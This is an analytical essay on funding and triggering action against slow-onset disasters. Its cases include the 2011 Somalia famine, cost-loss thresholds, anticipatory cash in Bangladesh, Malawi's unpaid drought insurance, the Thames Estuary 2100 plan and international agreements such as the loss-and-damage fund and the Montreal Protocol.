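The simplest way to pay for prevention is a yearly appropriation. For fiscal year 2026, Congress named 125 mitigation projects in 40 states and one tribal nation, worth more than $189 million in all, according to Who's on the Move's *FEMA makes $50 million available for mitigation projects in Southeastern States* (2026). A local politician can take credit for each project, which may help overcome voters' preference for relief spending. But a named project can win funding because its sponsor is influential, and nobody can plan a 30-year program around a yearly list.

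| | Yearly appropriation | Set-aside | Ring-fenced fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Projects that Congress names each year | The 6 percent for BRIC | The Delta Fund |
| Stability | Low, since lawmakers decide again every year | Moderate, but income rises and falls with disaster spending | High, as long as the contributions continue |
| Size | Whatever the project's supporters can negotiate | Potentially large, and grows without a new vote | Depends on what the government pays in |
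| Flexibility | High, because lawmakers can change priorities each year | High between projects, but the money comes from the emergency account | Low outside the fund's purpose, though unspent money carries over |
| Ease of cancellation | Easy, since lawmakers need only do nothing | Easy to stop future payments if the rule is optional, harder to take back reserved money | Harder to abolish, but a government can shrink the contributions |

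The set-aside is probably the best way to raise a large sum quickly, because nobody has to win a budget fight for prevention. But because it is tied to emergency spending, it produces little in a year with few disasters, and in a terrible year relief officials will want the money back. The Dutch fund doesn't compete with relief, but it needs a government willing to pay every year, even when there has been no recent flood to remind people why the fund matters.

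A combination could work better than either alone. A law could require a minimum yearly contribution to a ring-fenced fund, add a percentage of disaster spending, and let the fund lend to emergency relief only with a repayment date. The law should also pay for the staff who review applications. The wording of the duty to contribute matters. Congress wrote that the president "may" set aside the 6 percent. If it had written "shall", the states could probably have sued for the payments FEMA stopped making in March 2025 and for the money it tried to take back.

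## Triggers for emergencies that arrive slowly

An institution with plenty of money can still act too late if nobody has decided when to spend it. After an earthquake, the need to spend is obvious within minutes. A drought gives officials months of warning, but the warning doesn't oblige anyone to act, and on any given day they lose little by waiting another week. With a trigger, officials decide beforehand, under less pressure, when they will act, so they don't face that choice every day.

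### Somalia in 2011

In late 2010, drought ruined the harvest in southern Somalia. FEWS NET, a famine-warning network funded by the US government, and a UN food-security unit for Somalia were monitoring conditions. Between August 2010 and July 2011, they produced 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to aid agencies and donors (Bailey, *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, 2012). In March 2011, they specifically warned of famine (FEWS NET, *When early warning is not enough*, 2012).

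Donors hardly responded to the warnings. When the UN declared famine in two regions on July 20, 2011, they had given $309 million to that year's appeal for Somalia. A month later the total was $625 million, so they had given more in one month than in the previous seven. Aid agencies had been slow too, and had not asked for more money as the warnings grew more urgent.

*Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia* (Checchi and Robinson, 2013) estimated that the emergency caused about 258,000 deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, roughly half of them among children under five. Somalia had no reliable death records, so the researchers used 205 household surveys and a statistical model that filled the gaps from data on food prices, conflict, epidemics and aid. They then subtracted the deaths they would have expected without the emergency. That baseline is the most uncertain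 part of the estimate, and other ways of calculating it brought the total as low as 143,000.

Deaths rose above normal as early as October 2010, and from May 2011 they exceeded the baseline by more than 20,000 a month, or over 40,000 in May and June, before famine was declared. Deaths came before the declaration partly because the UN and its partners include them in the definition of famine. At least 20 percent of households must face an extreme lack of food, more than 30 percent of children must be acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 must be dying each day. A donor who waits for a declaration therefore waits until people are already dying at that rate. Philippe Lazzarini, the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia, accepted that "we could have done more before famine was declared" (UN News, *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children*,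 2013).

### Why donors waited

Bailey's study drew on interviews with 30 people who worked for donors, aid agencies and warning systems. Donor officials described a problem much like the mayor's with the flood project. An official who pays early for a famine that never comes has wasted taxpayers' money and is easy to identify, while one who pays late shares the blame with every other donor. If early aid prevents a famine, critics can still say that the warning was exaggerated.

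Another problem was that donors responded to deaths and malnutrition rates, while forecasters mostly reported rainfall, prices and numbers of people at risk. One donor said that FEWS NET's February 2011 warning about the coming rains was "not useful to unlock resources". Within the aid agencies, decisions were made at headquarters rather than by the local staff who had the information. Staff at one agency held back for fear of going over budget because they didn't know that internal funding rules would have covered them.

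But in Somalia, politics probably mattered more than any of this. The armed group al Shabaab controlled the famine areas and had banned most large aid organizations. American law also exposed aid workers to prison sentences of up to 15 years if supplies reached the group. Bailey's *Managing Famine Risk* reports that donors had halved aid in the three years before the famine.

ENN's *The 2011 famine in Somalia* summarizes research that lists five conditions for a timely response: presence on the ground, access to people in need, adequate funding, the capacity to deliver aid, and legal protection for those who deliver it. An agreed trigger can provide funding on time, but in Somalia it would not have changed the law or got aid workers past al Shabaab's restrictions.

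After the 2011 famine, donors and governments promised to act earlier. When drought returned, they kept those promises only half-heartedly, according to Community Jameel's *Dangerous Delay 2*, a follow-up to a report on the 2011 delay. By 2022, nearly half a million people in Somalia and parts of Ethiopia were living in famine-like conditions.

### When a forecast is worth acting on

Setting a trigger means choosing how likely a disaster must be before someone acts. Suppose early action costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if the disaster comes, and forecasters put the chance of disaster at *p*. Acting costs *C* whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing in a good year and *L* in a bad one, for an average of *p* × *L*. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when:

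*p* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

If animal feed for a drought-prone district costs $10 million and would prevent $50 million of losses (*L*), the district should buy it once the chance of drought passes 20 percent. Waiting costs an average of $15 million when the chance is 30 percent, which is more than the feed costs, but only $5 million when it is 10 percent. *L* includes only the losses the action can prevent. If a drought would do $80 million of damage without the feed and $30 million with it, *L* is $50 million.

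Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on AI weather forecasting, cites versions of it from 1952 and 1977. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the model outside meteorology, to decide when to send an answer for review instead of releasing it. If review costs 20 percent of the loss it would prevent, any answer with more than a 20 percent chance of a fault should go to a reviewer.

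Most alarms close to a 20 percent threshold will be false, which makes the rule hard to defend in public. Acting early costs $10 million, which is wasted if no drought comes. If a drought does come, acting early saves $50 million, and the net gain of $40 million is enough to cover four false alarms. An official who insists on being 90 percent sure is acting as if early action cost nearly as much as the disaster.

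An invented record of 100 seasons illustrates the choice between false alarms and missed crises. The forecast gives a 5 percent chance of crisis in 60 seasons, 15 percent in 20, 30 percent in 10, and 70 percent in the last 10. If those probabilities are accurate, 16 of the seasons will turn into crises. With the same costs as before, three possible triggers give these results:

| Act when the forecast exceeds | Times acted | Crises caught | False alarms | Crises missed | Total cost |
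|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 10 | 7 | 3 | 9 | $550 million |
| 20 percent | 20 | 10 | 10 | 6 | $500 million |
| 10 percent | 40 | 13 | 27 | 3 | $550 million |

Never acting would cost $800 million and always acting would cost $1 billion. Moving the trigger reduces either missed emergencies or false alarms but increases the other, and only a better forecast can reduce both.

The right threshold also depends on the action. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) explains that when the forecast chance of rain is 10 percent, people should protect themselves only if doing so costs less than a tenth of the possible loss. A drought plan can therefore have several triggers, with phone calls and stock checks at a low probability and food shipments at a higher one. Bailey recommends a similar sequence, starting with "no regret" measures, which are worth having even if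 the crisis never comes.

Bailey also gives real figures from a study for the UK's development department. In Wajir, a dry district of northern Kenya, an emergency response to one drought costs about $257 million and early action about $85 million. In southern Ethiopia, the figures are $1,614 million and $209 million. If early action made the whole emergency response unnecessary, donors should act once the chance of crisis reaches 33 percent in Wajir and 13 percent in southern Ethiopia.

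Bailey concludes that donors could act by mistake three times in Wajir, or eight times in southern Ethiopia, before they had spent as much as one emergency response costs. These counts are slightly too high because they leave out the cost of the early action that finally succeeds. With that cost included, donors break even after about two false alarms in Wajir and between six and seven in southern Ethiopia. But these figures cover only money, so a donor who puts any value on the lives saved should act at a lower probability.

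False alarms can also do harm beyond their cost. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) simulates a town where each false flood warning lowers trust, so residents prepare less and the next flood does more damage. In the simulation, forecasters should avoid low warning thresholds even if a false alarm costs nothing at the time, though the size of the effect will vary from place to place. *Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions* argues that planners must count the harm of acting in vain, and should check that their threshold still makes sense if their estimates of cost and loss are wrong.

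### Kenya's satellite trigger

Wajir was one of the places where help came late during the 2011 drought. Kenya's government spent very little in its northern drylands even in normal times, and Bailey reports that it was slow to respond. Later that year it created the National Drought Management Authority, a permanent body whose local offices publish monthly bulletins on conditions in drought-prone counties.

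The authority also runs the Hunger Safety Net Program, which pays regular cash to about 100,000 poor households in four northern counties. In a severe drought, the program makes payments to additional households. Officials decide when to do so largely from satellite measurements of how green the land is, which they convert into a vegetation condition index:

index = 100 × (current greenness − lowest on record) ÷ (highest on record − lowest on record)

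The index compares current greenness with past records for the same place and time of year, so a normal dry season does not look like a drought. If greenness has ranged from 0.20 to 0.60 in past Aprils and is now 0.26, the index is 15. The authority averages the index over three months. It treats an average between 10 and 20 as severe drought and anything below 10 as extreme drought. Still more households qualify in an extreme drought.

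The program registered households and opened bank accounts for them before it needed to pay them. This preparation probably matters as much as the satellite, because a timely trigger is of little use if officials then spend three months making a list of names. A permanent authority can also keep the list current between droughts.

But pasture turns brown only after the rains have failed, so the payments come quickly but only once a drought has begun. The index also cannot detect a jump in food prices or an outbreak of livestock disease. Local staff can see both, which is a good reason to keep publishing the bulletins alongside the index.

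### Cash before a flood in Bangladesh

Paying people before the harm starts requires a forecast, and the best-studied case is a river flood. In July 2020, the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) sent 4,500 taka (about $53, or two weeks of food spending) to each of 23,434 poor households along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh.

*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes two triggers. On July 4, forecasts gave a more than 50 percent chance that the river would rise above a level it reaches about once in five years and stay there for three days, so World Food Programme staff began phoning households to check their details. On July 11, a five-day forecast put the water more than 0.85 meters above the official danger level, which released money that a UN emergency fund had agreed to pay in advance. Over half the households received it on July 14, three days before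 the predicted peak at the main gauge. In 2019, cash from the same fund had reached flooded households about 100 days after the peak.

An administrative shortcut created a comparison group, although WFP did not choose recipients at random. To save time, WFP paid through a single mobile-money company, bKash. Households on the same lists got nothing if they had no working bKash account, although nearly all had access to some digital wallet. The researchers phoned 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had excluded, 10 to 12 weeks after the payments, and compared neighbors in the same villages. They phoned a smaller group again after five months.

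| Outcome | Without early cash | With early cash (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53 percent | 59 percent |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17 percent | 21 percent |
| Went a whole day without food during the flood | 29 percent | 11 percent |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey | 80 percent | 84 percent |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

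Households that received the cash also lost slightly fewer animals and crops. Their borrowing did not change detectably. After five months, they no longer had an advantage in children's meals or life satisfaction, but their adults were eating better than adults in the other households.

The largest effect, a reduction in going without food, is also the least certain. It comes from the smaller survey, in which people recalled a flood from five months earlier. The 2026 paper puts the reduction at 62 percent, but an earlier version, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, put it at 36 percent. Households with working accounts also had slightly more schooling than the other group, and the researchers had no data from before the flood to rule out other differences.

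The study did not compare early cash with the same sum paid soon after the flood, so it cannot isolate the benefit of timing. Pople and colleagues found hints that each extra day of warning helped, but these disappeared when they corrected for the number of outcomes tested. They also could not tell whether households prepared because they had money or because they took the payment as a sign that a flood was coming.

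Still, the study is good evidence that a trigger can work with thousands of real recipients. It also suggests that false alarms need not be very expensive, because if the flood had not come, the money would still have gone to poor families, who mostly spent it on food. Under the cost-loss rule, this lower cost of acting in vain justifies a lower threshold. But few hazards are as easy to forecast as the Jamuna's floods.

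### The payout that Malawi did not get

Every automatic trigger carries basis risk, the chance that its index does not match the harm people suffer. In 2015 Malawi bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency whose insurance company pools drought risk between countries. The premium was $4.7 million and the maximum payout was $30 million, according to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid.

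The insurer's computer model used satellite rainfall estimates to calculate whether a typical maize crop had received enough water. It converted any shortfall into a number of people affected, and then into the cost of helping them. Malawi would get a payout if the model estimated that more than 1.39 million people were in need and that the response would cost more than $58.58 million.

A severe drought followed, and in April 2016 Malawi's president declared a state of emergency. The next month, an official assessment with UN support found that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The model estimated 20,594, so the policy paid nothing. The model had also placed those people in the center of the country, whereas the assessment found the worst damage in the south.

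African Risk Capacity (2016) checked the rainfall data and found it accurate. It then surveyed farms with Malawian researchers and found that the model was based on a maize variety that takes 120 to 140 days to grow, while many farmers had switched to one that takes 90 days. A slow-growing crop can recover from a dry spell if rain comes later. The faster variety had less time to recover, and that season's rains suited it especially badly. Correcting the variety raised the model's estimate of people affected from about 20,000 to 2 million, which was enough for a payout.

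The insurer announced a payment of $8.1 million in November 2016, and the money arrived in January 2017. Malawi had planned to receive any payout in May and start distributing food by August. In July 2016 it estimated that the response would cost $395 million, of which it still had to find $304 million. The insurance covered about 2 percent of the total cost.

African Risk Capacity concluded that its model was sound and that the input data had been wrong. That explains the missing payout, but the corrected estimate was still less than a third of the official one. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, though Reeves points to several real omissions. The model left out rising food prices, as well as the floods and drought that had weakened many households the year before. Reeves wants donors to spend the money on social protection instead of insurance, and so has a reason to stress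 the failures. The insurer had paid $26 million to Mauritania, Niger and Senegal a year earlier, in return for $8 million in premiums. It also paid Malawi $11.2 million after a drought in 2024, according to AllAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group Issue $11.2 Million* (2024).

The mistake over maize would have done less damage if someone had been responsible for looking for it. Thresholds rest on assumptions about how people behave, and those assumptions go out of date. A yearly check of the main ones against a small field survey would probably have revealed the new maize before the drought. California's threshold for reporting AI incidents, which a later section covers, could also go out of date.

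Malawi's policy also had no process for reviewing a decision not to pay. Adding one is difficult because if governments can negotiate after the event, the politics and delay that the trigger was supposed to remove will return. Germany, one of the insurer's main backers, opposed any precedent for such negotiation. One compromise is a separate reserve, with a panel that can release money from it when the index misses a crisis but cannot block or delay an automatic payment. The reserve would add to the cost.

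### Who keeps measuring

A trigger also stops working if nobody collects the data. The United States created FEWS NET in 1985, during the Ethiopian famine (Michigan Public, 2025). Its analysts combine crop reports, market prices and satellite images, and often predict major food crises up to nine months ahead.

The network's website and data went offline in early 2025, after the Trump administration froze foreign aid. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) puts the suspension at six months. Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID’s flagship famine warning system, is back online* explains that contractors then restarted the work gradually, while control moved from USAID, the aid agency the administration was closing, to the State Department.

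The restored network has gaps. It stopped reporting on hunger in Gaza in the fall of 2025. In August 2026, aid workers noticed that updates on Somalia had stopped over the summer, and that Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen were missing from a regular forecast of food needs. About 6.5 million Somalis, a third of the population, were then acutely short of food. The United States had frozen nearly all its humanitarian aid to Somalia in January. The WFP had been feeding about 2 million people there each month, but by then it was feeding only 350,000, on half rations.

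Jeremy Konyndyk, a former USAID official who leads the charity Refugees International, told NPR that the administration did not want its own system to document the damage from its cuts. The State Department replied that coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost. On August 31 it said reporting on the three countries would resume in September. The motive is hard to prove, but the government has a clear conflict of interest because it cut the aid and also decides which countries the network covers.

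The main alternative, the UN-led Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, has the opposite weakness. It depends more on the cooperation of the countries it assesses. Sudan's government stopped working with it in 2024 (Michigan Public, 2025). Other governments have played down their own crises. Bailey notes that Ethiopia routinely lowered its yearly estimates of food aid needs and later had to raise them.

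A trigger is safer if it uses at least two data sources with different funders. The agreement should also specify what happens if a report is missing, such as automatically sending a survey team. Otherwise, a government can stop measuring to avoid a payment.

### Triggers set decades ahead

Engineers use a similar method for changes that take most of a century. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) proposes that planners list the possible actions and work out the conditions under which each would stop being good enough. Planners then map which actions could follow and watch for signs that it is time to switch. The Dutch Delta Program also plans this way.

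London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, shows how this produces a date. The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates that closes against high tides and storm surges. The plan assumes that the sea will rise 90 centimeters by 2100, but planners can adapt it to a rise of up to 2.7 meters, according to Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016). The method, which *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* sets out, has four steps:

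1. Choose an indicator, such as sea level, and the value at which the existing defenses will no longer be enough.
2. Use the measured rate of change to estimate when the indicator will reach that value.
3. Subtract the time needed to plan and build a replacement, which gives the date for a decision.
4. Move that date earlier to allow for uncertainty in the forecast.

Suppose a city's barrier will stop being adequate after another 50 centimeters of sea-level rise, and a new one takes 30 years to plan and build. If the sea rises 1 centimeter a year, it reaches the limit in 50 years, so the city has 20 years to decide. If it rises 1.25 centimeters a year, it reaches the limit in 40 years, and the city has only 10. A 25% faster rise halves the time left to decide because the new barrier still takes 30 years. Regular measurement therefore matters even when the limit seems far away.

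The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, reviews the indicators for its Thames Estuary 2100 plan every five years and updates the plan every ten, as its *Taking an adaptive approach* explains. The indicators include the condition of the defenses and the number of people and homes in the area. The ten-year review found the sea rising about as fast as expected, so 2070 remained the date for replacing or upgrading the Thames Barrier, according to Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023). But the agency moved the deadline for choosing an option from 2050 to 2040. It also brought forward the deadline for adapting defenses upstream of the Barrier by 15 years, to 2050, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

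The new date allows 30 years for design and construction instead of 20, which seems wise. Cloke, a critic quoted in e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, notes that the existing Barrier came 31 years after the 1953 flood. At that pace, a decision in 2050 would have produced a new barrier in about 2081. Cloke also objects to the whole approach, calling it "wait-and-see". Waiting does have a benefit, because a barrier designed today for the wrong sea level could be inadequate or needlessly expensive. But that benefit shrinks if planners underestimate how long construction takes.

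Planners can sometimes delay reaching the limit. The Barrier also closes to reduce flooding when the river is high after rain. According to the Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary*, the agency will stop using it for smaller river floods from 2035, once west London has other protection. Closing the Barrier less often reduces wear and leaves more time for maintenance.

The Thames plan lacks the advance commitment that made the Bangladesh payments quick, so reaching a threshold does not release any money. Much of the work also depends on other landowners, because the Environment Agency owns only 12 percent of the estuary's flood defenses. Ministers in 2040 could have excellent measurements and still put off the decision, as donors did over Somalia, unless an earlier government has at least set aside money for design work.

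## International disaster, climate and ozone agreements

London's next flood barrier needs a decision from one government, but many slow harms cross borders, and no government can order another to cut its emissions or stop making a chemical. The UN's disaster framework mentions slow-onset disasters but doesn't oblige anyone to act on them. The climate talks have produced a fund that covers slow-onset harm, but it had not paid any country by late October 2026. Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer under the ozone treaty.

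### The Sendai Framework

In March 2015, governments meeting in Sendai, Japan, adopted a 15-year plan for reducing disaster risk. According to PreventionWeb's *Sendai Framework at a Glance*, the plan covers sudden and slow-onset disasters, natural and man-made hazards, and technological risks. That scope includes sea-level rise and would also include an accident involving an AI system.

The framework has seven targets for 2030. Four are to reduce disaster deaths, the number of people affected, economic losses as a share of world output, and damage to infrastructure and basic services. The other three are to increase aid to developing countries, access to early warnings, and the number of countries with disaster strategies. The target for deaths is a lower average rate per 100,000 people in 2020–2030 than in 2005–2015. No single country can miss a target because the targets apply to the world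 as a whole.

The framework is also "voluntary and non-binding", according to the Asian Development Bank's page *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015*. Countries send their own figures to UNDRR, and nobody penalizes those that report late or not at all.

The reported death rate has roughly halved since the baseline decade, while the rate of people affected has risen. The fall in deaths is weak evidence that the framework reduced them, because the baseline decade included Cyclone Nargis in Myanmar and the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, which together killed hundreds of thousands of people. A decade without such an event would have a lower death rate whatever governments did.

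The targets also work poorly for slow-building risks. Officials can count a death or a ruined house only if they can link it to a disaster with a place and a date, which is seldom possible with desertification. The world could therefore meet every target while coasts and farmland steadily wore away.

UNDRR's mid-term review, published in March 2023, discussed advanced AI, along with synthetic biology and threats to human survival. Much of this came from the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a nonprofit in Geneva that had campaigned for attention to the subject. At UNDRR's request, the institute wrote a study with 30 strategies for governing AI and biotechnology, and the review cites that study several times. The institute also analyzed the reports that countries had submitted and found that almost none mentioned technological risk. The review is therefore evidence that UN officials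 were willing to raise the subject, but not that member states were worried about it.

At a UN meeting on the review in May 2023, Duncan Cass-Beggs, a former OECD foresight official, said no part of government or the UN was obviously responsible for AI risk, because the departments that know most about AI usually want to promote it. India's representative asked whether officials wanted "to create a fear that it can destroy the whole world" or to encourage the technology. The official summary said panelists encouraged disaster specialists to advocate for managing technological risks, but this did not commit anyone to act.

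Governments have not yet agreed on what will replace the framework after 2030. Maxime Stauffer, who co-leads the institute, told the meeting that a new framework might not be necessary, because the current one already covers technological risks and countries only need to implement it. The wording does cover them, but eight years after agreeing to it, hardly any governments had applied it to technology. A successor with the same scope and targets would probably have the same result. Even one target for slow risks, such as the number of countries that publish indicators for them, would give officials something to report.

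### Slow-onset harm in the climate talks

In climate policy, "loss and damage" means harm from climate change that countries have not prevented by cutting emissions or adapting. The earliest proposal to pay for it came in 1991, when Vanuatu, on behalf of small island states, suggested an international insurance pool to compensate countries for sea-level rise, a slow-building risk. Richer countries did not accept the idea, and the United States in particular resisted anything that might make it legally liable.

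At the 2010 climate talks in Cancún, governments agreed on a list of eight slow-onset events: sea-level rise, retreating glaciers, higher temperatures, more acidic oceans, salt buildup in soil and fresh water, spreading deserts, the decline of land and forests, and the loss of plant and animal species. The Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage (FRLD) uses the same eight in its definitions. Drought is not on the list, although UNDRR's glossary treats it as slow-onset. The list gave negotiators common terms but did not oblige anyone to act.

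Institutions followed slowly. Hong (2026), in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, dates the main ones:

- The Warsaw International Mechanism, which governments set up between 2013 and 2016, has a committee that collects knowledge and coordinates work, but it does not give out grants.
- The Santiago Network, set up between 2019 and 2023, connects developing countries with organizations that can give them technical help.
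- The FRLD, which governments agreed to create in 2022 and put into operation in 2023, is supposed to provide the money.

The fund's mandate covers both extreme weather and slow-onset events, according to the UN climate convention's page *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*. In that respect it handles both kinds of risk better than the American disaster law, under which eroding villages struggle to qualify for aid. However, the fund's size is a problem.

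| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Estimated need for economic damage in 2025 alone | $395 billion |
| Requests from developing countries by the end of June 2026 | $2.8 billion |
| Pledges | $822 million |
| Money available in July 2026 | $474 million |
| Reserved for start-up grants | $342 million |
| Set aside provisionally for Nepal | $21.6 million |
| Paid to countries by late October 2026 | None |

The estimate of need in Scoop's *Developing Countries Decry "Problematic" Loss And Damage Finance Gap* (2025) comes from a statement by the fund's board members from developing countries, who have an interest in a high figure. But countries have already requested more than three times the amount pledged. At the average request of $15.9 million, the start-up money would cover about 21 of the 176 applications.

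Countries have also not paid everything they pledged. Palmuu (2026), in *Loss & Damage Fund*, an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that by July 7 countries had not signed agreements for $197 million of their pledges, and had signed for another $128 million without yet paying it. Most pledges date from the fund's launch in late 2023, when countries pledged $661 million. All contributions are voluntary, and new pledges over the next two years came to only about $144 million, according to Climate Funds Update (2026). The first formal round of refilling the fund will start in 2027, and the board's co-chairs warned in a paper that the money could run out by the end of that year. Developed countries nonetheless rejected a proposal for a pledging event in 2026.

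The board has also been slow to spend its money. Its staff had four requests ready for the July meeting, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, worth $77.4 million. Hong (2026) reports in *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction Over World Bank Role* that the board did not consider them and postponed its next meeting from October to December 15–18 so that staff could prepare a first package. The World Bank holds the money as interim trustee, and its agreement with the fund requires recipient bodies to have safeguards equivalent to those of development banks. Hong reports that the Bank and the board disagree about how to judge equivalence. In July the board also could not settle who should sign the agreements for small grants that help countries prepare.

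Slow-onset harm has no protected share of the fund. SLYCAN Trust's *Key Decisions Ahead of the Seventh Meeting of the Fund* explains that start-up grants can cover it. According to a UNFCCC presentation summarizing the grant rules, each grant must be between $5 million and $20 million, and at least half the money is for small island states and the least developed countries. The presentation lists no minimum for slow-onset events. The minimum for islands may help indirectly, since many are losing land to the sea. But nothing in those rules prevents the fund from spending all its money on storms and floods, and an emergency soon tested them.

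### Nepal's appeal

On August 26, 2026, an avalanche of rock and ice in the Himalayas sent floods through valleys in Tibet and Nepal. By late October, searchers had recovered the remains of about 1,500 people, and at least 5,000 were missing. Drilled's *Nepal Floods Put Climate Loss and Damage Fund to the Test* reports that scientists linked the avalanche to melting permafrost and retreating glaciers. The UN lists glacial retreat as a slow-onset event, so a slow-onset event had contributed to a sudden disaster.

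Others disagreed about the cause. Awale's *Not the best climate for climate finance* describes skeptics who blamed the avalanche on geology and the number of deaths on recent building along the river. Both accounts could be partly right. A fund for climate damage, unlike ordinary disaster relief, invites this argument because its donors may want to know how much of the damage climate change caused.

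Two Nepali ministers wrote to the loss and damage fund five days after the flood, and the government then asked for $20 million, the most the fund allows for one project. The Lowy Institute's *Nepal’s floods will test whether loss and damage funds can actually work* notes that the funding window had closed and that the board had never made an emergency decision outside its normal calendar. On October 22, eight weeks after the flood, the board made its first such decision and provisionally set aside $21.6 million, including $1.6 million for administration. Nepal still had to submit a detailed proposal. The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal’s historic loss and damage allocation falls short of its needs* (2026) puts recovery and reconstruction costs at $4.7 billion, more than 200 times the allocation.

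At the UN climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November, developing countries wanted the fund to have agreed triggers, like the one that got cash to Bangladeshi households before the 2020 flood peaked. A draft decision asked the fund's board to consider "indicators and triggers" for rapid payment after an extreme event. The European Union objected that this would micromanage the board, and the chairs removed the wording. The final decision only encourages the board to learn from its experience, including the Nepal meeting. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), countries also failed to agree on the summit's main pact or to decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation funding.

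A campaigner quoted in Down To Earth's *‘We cannot accept another slow, bureaucratic climate fund’* wanted the fund to work mainly through rapid response, and complained that the board had chosen project grants that take months to approve. The campaigner said that some slow-onset damage can be anticipated, but most current needs are immediate. Project grants suit slow-onset harm better than floods, since a village that has to move in ten years can wait six months for a decision. But the board's only special meeting so far was about a flood, and it is unlikely to hold one for a slowly eroding village. Separate accounts would let the board pay for emergencies quickly without using up the money for slow-onset harm, though the fund has so little money that both accounts would be tiny.

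### How countries tighten the ozone treaty

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could drift upward and destroy ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before they had proof that CFCs had caused the hole. They agreed only that richer countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

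That would not have saved the ozone layer. But the treaty included a way to strengthen its own limits, and after changes in 1990 the full process worked like this:

1. Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost. They produce full assessments at least every four years. The technology panel, which includes engineers from the industries concerned, also reports every year on which substitutes work.
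2. Countries meet every year and can adjust the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones.
3. An adjustment binds every member about six months after formal notice, including any that voted against it. National parliaments do not have to ratify it.
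4. To add a new chemical, countries must amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only those that ratify it.
5. The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries the extra cost of complying, for example by converting a refrigerator factory. Donors refill it every three years, after the technology panel estimates how much it will need. Seven developing and seven developed countries oversee the spending.

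Members also may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which made it costly to stay out.

The process moved quickly. In 1990, countries replaced the 50 percent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The adjustments agreed in 1990 took effect in about eight months, while the amendment from the same meeting, which countries had to ratify, took just over two years and at first bound only some of them.

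Countries have since phased out about 99 percent of the controlled ozone-depleting substances. In its 2022 assessment, the scientific panel projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Recovery takes this long because some CFCs stay in the air for a century. NASA scientists simulated a world without the treaty and found that two-thirds of its ozone would have been gone by 2065.

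The treaty has also survived serious cheating. In 2018, American government scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by roughly a quarter since about 2012. Other researchers used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen most of the way back. Countries report their own production under the treaty, but those reports had not revealed the problem, which took about six years to detect through independent measurements.

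### An easier problem, or a better treaty

Ozone was an unusually favorable case for international agreement. A small number of companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply. Its managers opposed regulation at first, but in 1988 they promised to stop making CFCs and expected to sell the substitutes. Scientists could measure each gas in the air. US officials also estimated that cutting CFCs would cost Americans about $21 billion and, even if no other country acted, bring them benefits worth more than $1 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer.

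These figures gave the United States good reason to act without a treaty. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries would have chosen to make most of the early cuts anyway. This is plausible for rich countries in the late 1980s, but it explains less about what happened later.

China and India had growing refrigerator industries and little reason to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused, so both stayed out of the original treaty. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after the 1990 meeting had created the Multilateral Fund. The threat of trade restrictions probably influenced them too, but they had made it clear that they wanted financial help. Donors still support the fund. They agreed on $965 million for 2024 to 2026, which is more than the total pledges to the loss-and-damage fund, for a much smaller problem. It is easier to ask for money when an expert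 panel has calculated the cost of converting particular factories and the spending has an end date, neither of which is true of loss and damage.

The treaty applied the same procedures to methyl bromide, a pesticide that was harder to replace. Developed countries were supposed to stop using it in 2005, except for "critical" uses. That year the United States got exemptions equal to more than a third of its baseline use, largely for growers of crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, and it kept requesting exemptions for more than a decade. Global use still fell substantially, but the adjustment procedure did not make growers give up the pesticide when they had no good substitute.

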